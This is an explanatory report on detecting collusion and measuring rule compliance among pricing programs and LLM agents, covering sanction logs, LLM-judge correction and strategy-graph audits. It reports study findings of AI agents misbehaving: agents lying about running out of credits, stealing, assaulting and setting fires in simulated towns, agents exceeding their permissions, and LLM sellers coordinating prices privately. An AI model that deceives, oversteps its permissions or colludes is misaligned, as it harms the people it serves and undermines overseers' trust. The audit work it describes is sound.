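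Under this rule neither seller cheats, but weak demand sets off a price war after an average of ten rounds of restraint. In 1,200 rounds, there are about 100 price wars and no offences. Both sellers can work out that the other did not cheat, because cheating is unprofitable. They still have to carry out the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they didn't.

A price war can happen even when no seller has cheated. An analyst who assumes that every war is a punishment will look for a cheat who doesn't exist, and one who finds no cheat may wrongly conclude that the sellers were competing all along. Analysts can correct both mistakes with data on demand. In most rounds of a price war, demand is already back to normal but the price is 60, compared with 70 at the same demand before the war. Ordinary competition between the same sellers would not produce two prices for the same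 demand and costs. The log should therefore include the signal that the sanctioner reacted to, even when the target did nothing wrong.

Real price wars may not end as neatly. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested this theory in a laboratory and found that permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. If the wars in the example never ended, restraint would last ten rounds on average, and the log would contain one war without an end date. Participants in the experiment also colluded more when they could monitor each other. Information about demand should help sellers avoid punishing each other by mistake, but it did not help participants collude and sometimes reduced cooperation.

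### How the Sugar Institute handled cheating

Sellers that can talk can also ask about a suspicious price. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied detailed notes on the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners that came before the Supreme Court in 1936. The refiners used the meetings to interpret their agreement and to decide whether a member had cheated. They also explained their own moves in advance so that the others would not mistake these moves for cheating. Some members did cheat, but the others retaliated only in a limited way, contrary to what standard theories predict.

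In a companion chapter, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, Genesove and Mullin explain that the Institute enforced rules of trade, laid down in a "Code of Ethics", that were meant to expose price cuts. Because all refiners had to do business in the same way, they had fewer ways to hide a discount. The code raised prices even though the Institute never fixed prices, production quotas or market shares. Read on its own, the code could be mistaken for a set of rules about fair dealing, much as the ban on misleading listings seems harmless in the invented marketplace.

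A log limited to retaliation would have missed most of this cartel's work, which belonged in the evidence and review fields. The same could happen with LLM agents. Two agents with a private channel can settle in one message whether a low price came from weak demand, and so avoid a price war that agents unable to communicate would have fought. Their log would contain fewer sanctions even though their collusion was more stable. An operator should therefore store the agents' messages with the sanctions.

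### LLM agents that can punish each other

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents will pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, each member then received another 20 tokens, which it could keep or spend to reward or punish other members. Each token spent either added one token to another member's payoff or removed three.

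If all seven agents are in the same group, a token in the pot returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it. An agent therefore gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. The other six can cancel this gain by spending one token each, which removes 18 tokens from that agent. Each member of the group with sanctions ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes fully, and with 40 if nobody contributes.

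The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
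| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. The models that reason before they answer (the o1 and o3-mini versions) contributed less than the others. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each.

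The models with the most punishment relative to rewards were not the most cooperative. GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished and never free-rode, while nearly a third of the contributions in the high-effort o3-mini run were at the free-riding level. Ranking cooperation by penalties alone would put these two in the wrong order. The ratio also doesn't measure the number of punishments, because a group that rarely rewards anyone can have a high ratio after only a few punishments.

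A log of penalties also misses sanctions that work through rewards. If six agents each give 3 tokens to one another but none to the seventh, the seventh misses out on 18 tokens, as much as six punishments would take from it. To detect this, the log would need to include rewards, and the analyst would have to look for agents that others leave out.

The agents' stated reasons sometimes did not match their actions. An o1-preview agent wrote that it would contribute all 20 tokens and then contributed 10. An o1-mini agent contributed 10 tokens in the first round, and the others punished it so heavily that its payoff fell below zero. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. A sanction log would show no further sanctions against this agent, so it would look as if punishment had made it cooperate.

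One run with o3-mini at medium effort produced an empty log because no agent punished or rewarded another. All seven agents chose the group with sanctions and contributed 10 tokens in every round, which left each with 46 tokens instead of the possible 52. The agent whose notes the researchers published wrote repeatedly that the ability to sanction helped keep the others in line. A Llama agent called the power to sanction, "though not yet utilized", a crucial tool for maintaining cooperation.

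An experimenter can test such claims by weakening the threat. In a further run, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made each punishment token remove one token instead of three. Six agents that spent one token each could then remove 6 tokens from a free rider, far less than the 15.4 it gained. The Llama agents contributed 18.8 tokens on average, compared with 18.7 before. The threat of punishment was probably not what kept their contributions high, despite what they wrote. This evidence comes from a single run, and the rewards, which were unchanged, may have helped keep contributions high.

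Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, found the opposite with rule-based programs that fished from a shared lake. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, overfishing increased and the stock collapsed sooner. The programs used formulas to punish catches above a limit and to copy more successful neighbours, so the result does not carry over to LLMs.

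The study also had groups of ten LLM agents fish a simulated lake for up to 50 rounds, with ten runs per condition. In each round, the agents chose how hard to fish, could punish one another, and then proposed and voted on a common policy. A run ended early if the fish ran out or an agent starved. When the fish regrew quickly, groups using DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to 50 rounds, while groups using Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival in these runs, but only 6% when the fish regrew slowly.

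Punishment's contribution to these differences is unknown, because the researchers did not remove punishment alone from the LLM groups or report how often the agents used it. In tests with three of the models, they removed the vote, the information about successful neighbours, or both. Groups that kept only the vote lasted 27 rounds on average, and groups with neither lasted 16.

The sanction log from these runs would not be enough to answer the question either. The instructions told each agent to return only the number of the villager it wanted to punish, so the log contains no reasons. The study's list of parameters also sets the cost of punishing at zero. Paying to punish would be some evidence that an agent cares about the rule, but punishing for free is much weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues could ask each agent for its reason for punishing, although having to give one might change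 whom it punishes.

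## How is compliance with a shared rule measured?

A sanction log mostly covers occasions on which something went wrong. To learn how well a rule holds, an operator also has to count the occasions on which agents followed it and nothing happened. The compliance rate is

(occasions on which agents followed the rule) / (occasions on which the rule applied).

An operator can get very different compliance rates from the same data by changing the rule, the set of occasions or the unit of counting.

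### Two rules with the same rate

In the invented marketplace, the five sellers posted 20 misleading listings and made 20 price cuts in 200 seller-rounds. They followed the written rule on listings in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%, and the unwritten rule against price cuts at the same rate. The agents punished price cuts nearly five times as often as misleading listings, but this difference doesn't appear in the compliance rates. The measured rate also depends on the exact wording of the rule. If the price rule only forbids prices below 1.80, and six of the cuts stopped at or above that level, compliance with it is 93%.

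The denominator of 200 includes many seller-rounds in which the seller had no reason to cut its price, for instance because it was about to run out of stock. Suppose a cut would have been profitable in only 50 seller-rounds, and all 20 cuts happened in those. Compliance in those 50 is then 30/50, or 60%. Compliance in the other 150 is 100%, but this is no evidence that anyone follows the rule, because a seller that knew nothing of the rule would also have kept its price.

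Before looking at what the sellers did, the operator should use demand and costs to work out in which rounds a price cut was tempting. Otherwise it is too easy to assume afterwards that cuts looked profitable only in the rounds when sellers made them.

The unit of counting can also hide who breaks a rule. The compliance rate per seller-round is 90% whether seller A made all 20 cuts or each of the five sellers made four. In the first case, A complied in half of its 40 rounds and the other four always complied, so 80% of sellers never broke the rule. In the second case, that share is zero.

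*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents exceed their permissions, with four attempts at each task. Among tasks in which an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in roughly 85% of attempts. At that rate, an agent that oversteps in 20% of all attempts would do so at least once in about 24% of tasks, compared with 59% if the attempts were independent. An operator who saw only the rate per attempt would not know that the failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

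### Finding a rule that nobody wrote down

An analyst must identify an unwritten rule before measuring compliance with it. A sanction log is little help when most agents comply, so *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) proposes learning the rule from the compliant agents' behavior instead. This requires knowing what else the agents could have done and what they would have gained by it, so in a market the analyst must again find the rounds in which breaking the rule would have been profitable.

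*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that keep a separate degree of belief in each candidate rule. Whenever another agent acts, they compare how likely that action would be with and without the rule. An analyst can make the same comparison. Suppose a seller that knows of a price floor passes up a profitable price cut 60% of the time, and a seller without such a rule does so 10% of the time. Each time a seller passes up a profitable cut, the odds that the floor exists are multiplied by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each time a seller makes one, they are multiplied by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the analyst initially gives the floor a 1% chance of existing, that rises to 69% after sellers pass up three profitable cuts, then falls to 49% if the next seller cuts its price.

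This compares only the explanations the analyst has thought of. For example, a program that never tries lower prices also passes up profitable price cuts, and an analyst who doesn't consider that possibility will attribute its behaviour to the price floor.

The analyst then has to test the rule on rounds that weren't used to find it. If the analyst sets the floor at the lowest price anyone charged, compliance in those rounds is 100% whatever the sellers did. Trying many candidate rules, such as "don't cut the price right after B has" or "don't cut it twice in a row", also inflates compliance, but less visibly. Suppose there is no rule and sellers take half of their profitable cuts at random. A candidate that applies on ten occasions then has about a 1% chance of reaching at least 90% compliance. If the analyst tries 100 unrelated candidates, the chance that at least one does so is about two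 thirds. On new rounds, compliance with that candidate would fall to around 50%.

The new rounds should come from a different run if possible. Neighbouring rounds in one run resemble each other, so a rule that fits round 31 by accident will often fit round 32 too.

### Correcting for a faulty judge

A program can count price cuts, but deciding whether a listing is misleading takes judgement, and operators increasingly leave this to an LLM. LLM judges make mistakes. The one that Ye and Steinhardt used to find rule-breakers agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents, and its errors tended to be missed violations rather than false alarms. The agreement rate alone is not enough to correct the measured violation rate, because missed violations lower that rate and false alarms raise it.

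With the two error rates, the correction is simple. Suppose people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions and found that it catches 80% of violations and clears 95% of compliant rounds. It flags 10% of all rounds. If v is the true violation rate, the flags consist of 80% of the violations and 5% of everything else:

0.10 = 0.80 × v + 0.05 × (1 − v).

Solving for v gives

v = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75 ≈ 6.7%.

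So compliance is 93.3%, not 90%. In 1,000 rounds there are about 67 violations. The judge catches 53 of them and wrongly flags 47 of the 933 compliant rounds. This means 47 of its 100 flags are wrong, although it clears 95% of compliant rounds.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when what the judge looks for is rare and too low when it is common. For the judge in the example, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a violation rate of 20%.

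The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. If the error rates come from 100 violations and 100 compliant rounds that people checked, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from zero to about 12%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because nearly all rounds are compliant and a small error in that rate affects all of them. Checking 180 compliant rounds and 20 violations instead takes the same amount of work and narrows the interval to between 1% and 12%.

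*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models. Suppose the judge flags 10% of rounds for each of two sellers' agents, but clears only 92% of compliant rounds for the second agent, perhaps because that agent writes more bluntly. The second agent's true violation rate is 0.02/0.72, or 2.8%. An operator who applies the first agent's error rates to both will conclude that they break the rule equally often. The problem is worse with a less accurate judge, because the correction divides by a smaller number. If the judge correctly classifies 60% of violations and 60% of compliant rounds, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged rounds becomes an error of five points in the estimated violation rate.

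### Count runs, not rounds

An operator with thousands of rounds may still have very little evidence. Suppose the operator runs the marketplace ten times, which gives 2,000 seller-rounds. In nine runs the sellers never cut a price, and in the tenth they cut prices in every round, so compliance is 90%. Treating the seller-rounds as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, which seems very precise.

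But the sellers in a run react to each other. Once one cuts its price, the others have a reason to follow, so the 200 cuts in the bad run may all result from a single decision. The operator has therefore learned only that nine groups out of ten kept the rule. The 95% interval for the share of groups that would keep it runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The operator needs more runs to narrow this interval, since making the existing runs longer would hardly help.

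*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) correctly accounts for the dependence between decisions in the same run. Each run has 12 agents and 20 rounds, or up to 240 decisions, but the paper groups errors by run, which leaves ten independent observations for each model and condition. Compliance in a live market is harder to measure because the market runs only once. Its operator can compare separate groups of sellers, or long periods far enough apart that one price war does not affect both.

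### Why do the agents comply?

Even an accurate rate leaves open why agents follow the rule. They may fear sanctions, they may be repeating a habit, or the rule may tell them to do what they would have done anyway. They may also follow it because they expect the others to. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time:

| Reason for complying | Nobody is watching | Breaking the rule pays more | New partners, no history |
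|---|---|---|---|
| It pays anyway | No change | Compliance ends once a breach pays | Depends on the new payoffs |
| Fear of sanctions | Compliance falls | Compliance ends once the gain exceeds the expected penalty | Depends on whether they expect sanctions |
| Habit | No change | No change | No change if the setting looks familiar |
| Others are expected to comply | No change at first | Compliance may weaken | Depends on what they expect of the new partners |

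Raising the gain from breaking the rule is particularly useful because it tests whether fear of sanctions alone explains compliance. In the marketplace, the expected penalty for a price cut was 21 euros. If only fear holds sellers back, they should start cutting prices once a cut earns them more than that. If they still comply when a cut would earn them 40 euros, they have some other reason to comply.

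The last row of the table requires a different kind of evidence. Muralidharan and colleagues had LLM agents contribute to a common pot and, after every round, privately asked each one what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. In groups that could talk, the spread between agents' answers fell from 0.85 to 0.10 tokens for the typical contribution and from 1.01 to 0.32 for the acceptable one, out of a possible 10 tokens. The answers also predicted behavior. An agent raised its next contribution by about 0.21 tokens for every token it had fallen short of what it called acceptable.

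However, asking the questions changed the agents' behaviour. Their answers became part of their instructions for the next round, and contributions were 0.6 to 1.4 tokens higher than in groups that were not asked. An operator can avoid this by putting the questions to a copy of the agent and then discarding it. The four models were also small and mostly old (GPT-4o-mini and three with seven or eight billion parameters). GPT-4o-mini gave no answer about the acceptable contribution a quarter of the time, and the answers it did give did not predict what it did next.

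### Agents that always contribute

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good examples lead to lasting compliance. Ten players started with 10 tokens each and decided in every round how much of their wealth to put into a common pot. The game tripled the pot and divided it equally, so each token returned only 0.3 to the player who gave it. In some groups, one or two of the ten players were "anchoring agents", simple programs that always gave everything. The others ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Sessions also differed in whether players saw individual contributions and whether they knew that the game would end after ten rounds. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 108 sessions.

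Without anchoring agents, the share that players contributed started at around 55% and fell by about three percentage points per round. One anchoring agent nearly stopped the decline, and with two, the share rose by about one point per round. Making individual contributions visible helped about as much as adding one anchoring agent.

In round 11, the researchers had each agent play a single game with "9 new strangers" and no anchoring agents, keeping only a summary of its own beliefs. On average, agents from groups that had included anchoring agents did not give a statistically detectable amount more than the rest. Giving depended much more on the model. Gemini agents remained generous, DeepSeek agents gave about 4 of 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 agents gave very little.

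Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied without adopting the norm. The result fits that conclusion, but the test could hardly have produced any other result, because playing the game does not change an LLM's parameters and any lasting effect after the switch had to come through the short summary. The switch also removed the anchoring agents, the history and all future rounds at once, so the test can't show which of them had kept contributions up.

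The one exception was the GPT-4.1 agents that had played in public with two anchoring agents, which gave noticeably more in round 11. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a mask that the model wore under scrutiny and dropped when the scrutiny ended. But these agents kept giving after the public game was over, which is some evidence against that interpretation.

The paper also reports that agents in groups with two anchoring agents became more pessimistic and more inclined to free-ride. They underestimated the others' contributions by an extra 5.0 percentage points and gave 4.1 points less relative to their own estimate. Together, these mean they gave 9.1 points less than the average of the other players. But that average includes the anchoring agents, which give 100%. If each of the eight LLM agents gives 59%, the average among the nine others is (2 × 100 + 7 × 59)/9, or about 68%, which is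 9 points more, whatever the agents believe or intend. The combined shortfall may therefore result only from how the average is calculated. When perfectly compliant agents are planted in a group, the average used to judge the other agents has to exclude them.

### Five simulated worlds

Most of these problems occur together in an experiment by Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents. The company's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated towns that ran for 15 days, each with ten LLM agents in the same roles. Agents could write blogs, vote on laws and trade credits, which they needed to stay alive. They could also punch each other, steal credits and set buildings on fire. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. A longer paper, *Emergence World* by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), explains how the company counted.

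| Town | Crimes | Violations per action | Flags by an LLM judge | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 5.3% | 1,018 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 0.04% to 4.2%, by model | 600 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 4.6% | 414 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0% | 29 | 18 |

The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 46 crimes a day. The Gemini town's total was almost four times as high because all the Grok agents were dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also neglected to keep themselves alive and died within a week, so their low count reflects how little they did as much as any respect for the law.

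The Claude town's perfect record depends on which rule is measured. Only a successful punch, theft or arson counted as a "crime". Several Claude agents told others they had run out of credits and would shut down, though the town's accounts showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims, more than in any other town. It is unclear whether these claims broke a rule, because the paper first lists deception among the things the agents were told not to do and later describes it as breaking no explicit rule. In the Euronews report *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, Desmarais lists deception among the forbidden acts and then says there was no crime in the Claude town.

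The count again depends on the unit. The judge flagged 29 actions in the Claude town, but they belonged to about six episodes, since an agent that told the same lie to five others got five flags. The judge also made many mistakes. In the mixed town, it flagged 28 actions as deceptions. The researchers confirmed 12, found that seven were not deceptions, and could not check the other nine. The judge sometimes flagged an agent for truthfully reporting a theft. The researchers did not check a sample of the actions that the judge had cleared, so the formula above can't be used to estimate how many deceptions it missed.

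For the mixed town, the two publications give 352 crimes and 237 "explicit violations". The 237 include at least one threat, which should not count under the paper's definition. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 and a third committed three, so even the rate for a single model does not show the large differences between its agents.

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents broke rules in the mixed town but not in the Claude town, and suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from others. The evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. A Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade threatened it and stole from it twice. Nobody burned down a home in the Claude town, so its agents never faced the same provocation. Kade may have learned a norm from its neighbours, or any Claude agent might have reacted this way without learning one.

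The company ran each town several times and reports that the overall pattern was consistent, but it published figures from only one run of each. A comparison between models therefore has only one independent observation per model. The company also designed the towns, chose which runs to show and uses the results to argue for formally verified safety systems. It says the results are not causal claims about the models.

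The instructions also gave agents a reason to break the rule in ordinary play. They said that punching and intimidating others would raise an agent's "influence", one of the needs it had to maintain, but also that violence was criminal. Some agents had more reason than others, since one role description told its agent to "take what you can" and another recommended physical confrontations.

The violation rates in the table are violations divided by all actions, including blog posts and walks through town, so an agent that writes a lot looks more law-abiding. An outsider could calculate a better rate for theft from the logs the company has released. An agent can steal only from someone close by, so the denominator should be the number of times it stood next to an agent that had credits.

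## What does a map of a pricing policy reveal?

If two sellers never cut their prices, neither a sanction log nor a compliance rate shows how they would react to a cut. An auditor who can query both pricing programs can find out by building a strategy graph, which maps every possible combination of prices to the prices the programs would set next. The forced price cut described earlier follows a single path through this graph.

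The auditor first freezes the two programs so that they stop learning. The auditor then gives both programs each possible combination of last round's prices, called a state, records the price each program would charge next, and draws an arrow from that state to the new pair of prices. If each seller can choose among 15 prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, so the auditor queries each program 225 times. The auditor doesn't need sales data, costs or source code.

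### The smallest map

Suppose each of two sellers can charge only a high price (H) or a low price (L). The market then has four states, HH, HL, LH and LL, with the first seller's price written first. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, H could be the monopoly price of 1.92 and L the competitive price of 1.47. Each seller earns 33.75 at HH and 22.3 at LL. If only one charges L, it earns about 36.8 and the other earns 11.8.

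A program that remembers one round chooses H or L for each of the four states, so there are 16 possible programs. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) checked all 16 and found that, apart from a few coincidences in the payoffs, only three can be an equilibrium when both sellers use the same program. One always charges L. Another charges H after the two prices matched and L after they differed, so it punishes for one round and then returns to H. The third charges H only after HH, so it punishes forever.

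Under the forgiving program, a seller that undercuts at HH moves the market to HL or LH. Both sellers then charge L for one round, and because their prices match again, both return to H. The seller that undercut gains 3.05 in the first round and loses 11.45 in the next, so undercutting doesn't increase its total profit if δ is at least 3.05/11.45, or about 0.27. Permanent punishment lowers this threshold to about 0.21. Always charging L is an equilibrium at any δ.

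*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a few numbers to summarise such graphs. Every state has exactly one arrow leading out of it, so the market must eventually enter a loop that it never leaves, called the attractor. The attractor is often a single state that leads back to itself, but it can be longer. For example, if each seller copies the other's last price, HL leads to LH and LH leads back to HL.

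The attractor's in-degree is the number of arrows that lead into it, including its arrow to itself. If the attractor is a loop of several states, its in-degree is the average per state. A state's path length is the number of steps from it to the attractor. A state's betweenness is the number of states whose path to the attractor passes through it, counting the state itself. Eschenbaum and Meylahn use the highest betweenness of any state outside the attractor.

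| | Always low | Punish once, then forgive | Punish forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH leads to | LL | HH | HH |
| HL and LH lead to | LL | LL | LL |
| LL leads to | LL | HH | LL |
| Attractor | LL | HH | LL, with HH apart |
| In-degree | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average path length | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| Highest betweenness | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the forgiving graph, HL and LH can reach HH only through LL. LL therefore has a betweenness of 3, the maximum possible when three states lie outside the attractor. When both programs always charge L, every other state leads straight to LL, so no state lies on another's path.

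Permanent punishment splits the graph into two parts. HH leads only to itself, and the other three states end in LL. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the largest part, so the policy looks competitive even though the sellers could be charging H indefinitely.

The measures also don't depend on the price level. If both programs always charge H, every state leads straight to HH, and every measure has the same value as for two programs that always charge L. High betweenness therefore indicates a detour on the way back to the usual price, not a high price.

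The graph can reveal punishment that an inspection of a program's inputs would miss. Harrington's proposed ban targets programs that react to a rival's past prices. But in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, programs that received only their own past prices learned to punish themselves after a price cut, which was enough to keep prices high. An auditor can use the graph to trace the cheating seller's price as it falls and then recovers. Betweenness may be lower here because each seller punishes only itself, so the two sellers' detours need not pass through the same state.

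### From equilibria to learned policies

Eschenbaum and Meylahn started with a version of the same market that has three prices: the competitive price, the monopoly price and the midpoint between them. This version has nine states and 101 equilibria across all discount factors, and each equilibrium gives one strategy graph. They grouped the equilibria by the price at the main attractor and averaged the measures within each group.

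| | Competitive price (28) | Midpoint price (48) | Monopoly price (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest betweenness, out of 8 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| In-degree | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Average path length | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.96 |

Betweenness is 1 in all 28 equilibria in the competitive group and at least 3 in the other 73, so it completely separates the two groups. But 27 of the 28 also contain a higher price protected by permanent punishment. An auditor who flagged every graph with a betweenness above 1 would catch 73 of the 100 equilibria that can sustain a price above the competitive level, and miss 27. Only one equilibrium is competitive throughout, so this set provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

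The number of attractors has the same problem as a measure. Eschenbaum and Meylahn expected collusive graphs to have fewer attractors, and the averages are 1.0 in the monopoly group and 2.2 in the competitive group. However, the extra attractors in the competitive group include high prices sustained by permanent punishment, while the one fully competitive equilibrium has a single attractor. An auditor who took several attractors as a sign of competition would therefore classify the equilibria with permanent punishment as competitive and the fully competitive one as collusive.

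The researchers then tested learned policies. They trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices each, at discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. They trained another 600 pairs with five prices, using a variant that updates its policy in large batches. A third set combined 500 pairs trained at a discount factor of 0.95 with 500 new pairs made up of programs from different runs. The next table shows how strongly each measure correlates with profit. A value of 1 means that profit rises in a straight line with the measure, −1 means that it falls in a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

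| | 101 equilibria | Q-learning | Batch variant | Original and rematched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest betweenness | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| In-degree | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| Average path length | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.67 means that betweenness accounts for about 45% of the variation in profit. This is fairly strong for a measure that uses no prices or costs, but it would leave many individual cases unclear. Eschenbaum and Meylahn, whose paper is a preliminary draft, do not propose a cutoff, so they report no detection or false alarm rates. They describe the method as a screen to complement evidence on prices and quantities.

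The rematched pairs show how false alarms could arise. Their profits averaged only 14% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, compared with 65% for the original pairs. Yet on average 89 of the 224 other states led through a single bottleneck, left over from policies that had learned to collude with a different partner. Among the rematched pairs, betweenness was almost unrelated to profit. A strict cutoff might reduce false alarms, because in the most profitable original pairs the bottleneck typically lay on the paths from 223 of the 224 other states. Nobody has yet tested such a cutoff on new data.

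An auditor who finds a bottleneck should look at its prices, which are known from building the graph. If they are well below the prices at the attractor, the detour is a price war. This comparison requires no estimate of the competitive price. The auditor should also check which deviations lead to the bottleneck. Price rises can set off price wars too, and a bottleneck that follows both rises and cuts is weaker evidence of a threat against undercutting.

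Labelling the states with prices would also help detect permanent punishment, since an attractor at HH would then stand out. *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026) describes an audit that compares each attractor's price with the competitive and monopoly prices. However, the audit weights each attractor by the share of states that lead to it. If no other state leads to HH, its weight would be only 1/4 in the four-state graph and 1/225 in a graph with 15 prices. It is better to find the market's current state and examine the part of the graph that contains it.

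### More states and more arrows

If each of n sellers chooses among m prices and remembers l rounds, the number of states is m raised to the power n × l. With 15 prices, two sellers that remember two rounds have 50,625 states, and five sellers that remember one round have 759,375. A conventional program that answers 1,000 questions a second would cover all 759,375 states in 13 minutes. But for two sellers that remember 100 rounds, the number of states has 236 digits.

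Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that a learning program could not handle so many states either, so it would probably use a simplified summary of the past. An auditor who knows the summary can map that instead. The auditor can also sample states. If two sellers have 15 prices each, either can deviate from the current prices in 14 ways, and the auditor can follow the path from each of the 28 deviations. This covers every one-round price cut by a single seller but may miss the bottleneck elsewhere in the graph. For neural networks that also track their remaining stock, *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) plots the responses as surfaces instead of listing states.

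Changes in demand are easier to include. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) adds the level of demand to each state, producing a graph with 242 states. Since demand can be high or low in the next round, a state can have several arrows leading out of it. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the attractor is then a set of states that the market never leaves once it enters, and the analyst calculates the share of time the market spends in each state.

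When sellers change their prices at different times, the graph also has extra arrows, because each state needs one for every seller that might move next. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) compares such graphs for pairs of Q-learning programs with four prices each. When the programs saw the rival's current price, the graph still had a central low-price state, but it was less distinct. When they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, the graph had no such state. Further runs with 15 prices showed little collusion in that second case, which probably explains why the central state was missing. But an auditor would need a new definition of betweenness for these graphs, because a state no longer has a single path to the attractor.

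### Programs that keep learning

A frozen copy of a pricing policy may soon be out of date if the program is still learning. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, had two programs play a game with two actions while they kept learning and trying random moves. No pair of policies lasted, so the researchers measured how much time the programs spent in each. The programs spent almost no time in the equilibrium with permanent punishment. Which of the other two equilibria dominated depended on the payoffs and the settings.

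Meylahn and Schäfer predict which policy the programs will end up with by comparing how easily a small error in what a program has learned could make it leave each one. In the two-price market above, a forgiving seller at HH is better off charging H than L by 11.45 × δ − 3.05, which is at most 8.4. If both always charge L, a seller is better off charging L than H by 22.3 − 11.8 = 10.5. By this reasoning, "always low" is more robust at every δ, even though the forgiving rule is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.27. The prediction ignores much of the learning process, but it scored between 0.85 and 0.95 in simulations, on a scale where always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

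An auditor of such programs should take repeated snapshots and estimate how much of the time the market follows a punishing policy, because a single snapshot might fall in a competitive period or a brief collusive one. This approach has been worked out only for the smallest game, with two sellers, two actions and one round of memory.

### LLM agents

An LLM can give different answers to the same question. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct texts in roughly a quarter of repeated runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Different texts can still contain the same price. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that hardware differences hardly affect a model's word choices when those choices are nearly certain, but do affect them when a word's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. So the answers should be most stable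 in states where the agent clearly prefers one price.

The auditor can deal with this by asking each question many times and estimating a probability for each arrow. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such probabilities for agents that could cooperate or betray each other. An agent running on an Anthropic model cooperated again 62.6% of the time after the other side had betrayed it, and 64.7% of the time after betraying the other side. If two such agents were sellers and chose independently, a mismatch would lead straight back to HH in 41% of cases and to LL in only 13%, so LL would hardly be a bottleneck.

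Randomness also makes permanent punishment less of a blind spot. Suppose each agent independently charges the wrong price in 5% of rounds. Two agents that punish forever leave HH after about ten rounds on average and return only when both make a mistake in the same round, so they spend 2.5% of the time there, compared with 82% for two forgiving agents. Permanent punishment is therefore mainly a concern with programs that make no mistakes, including any that a firm designs to pass this audit.

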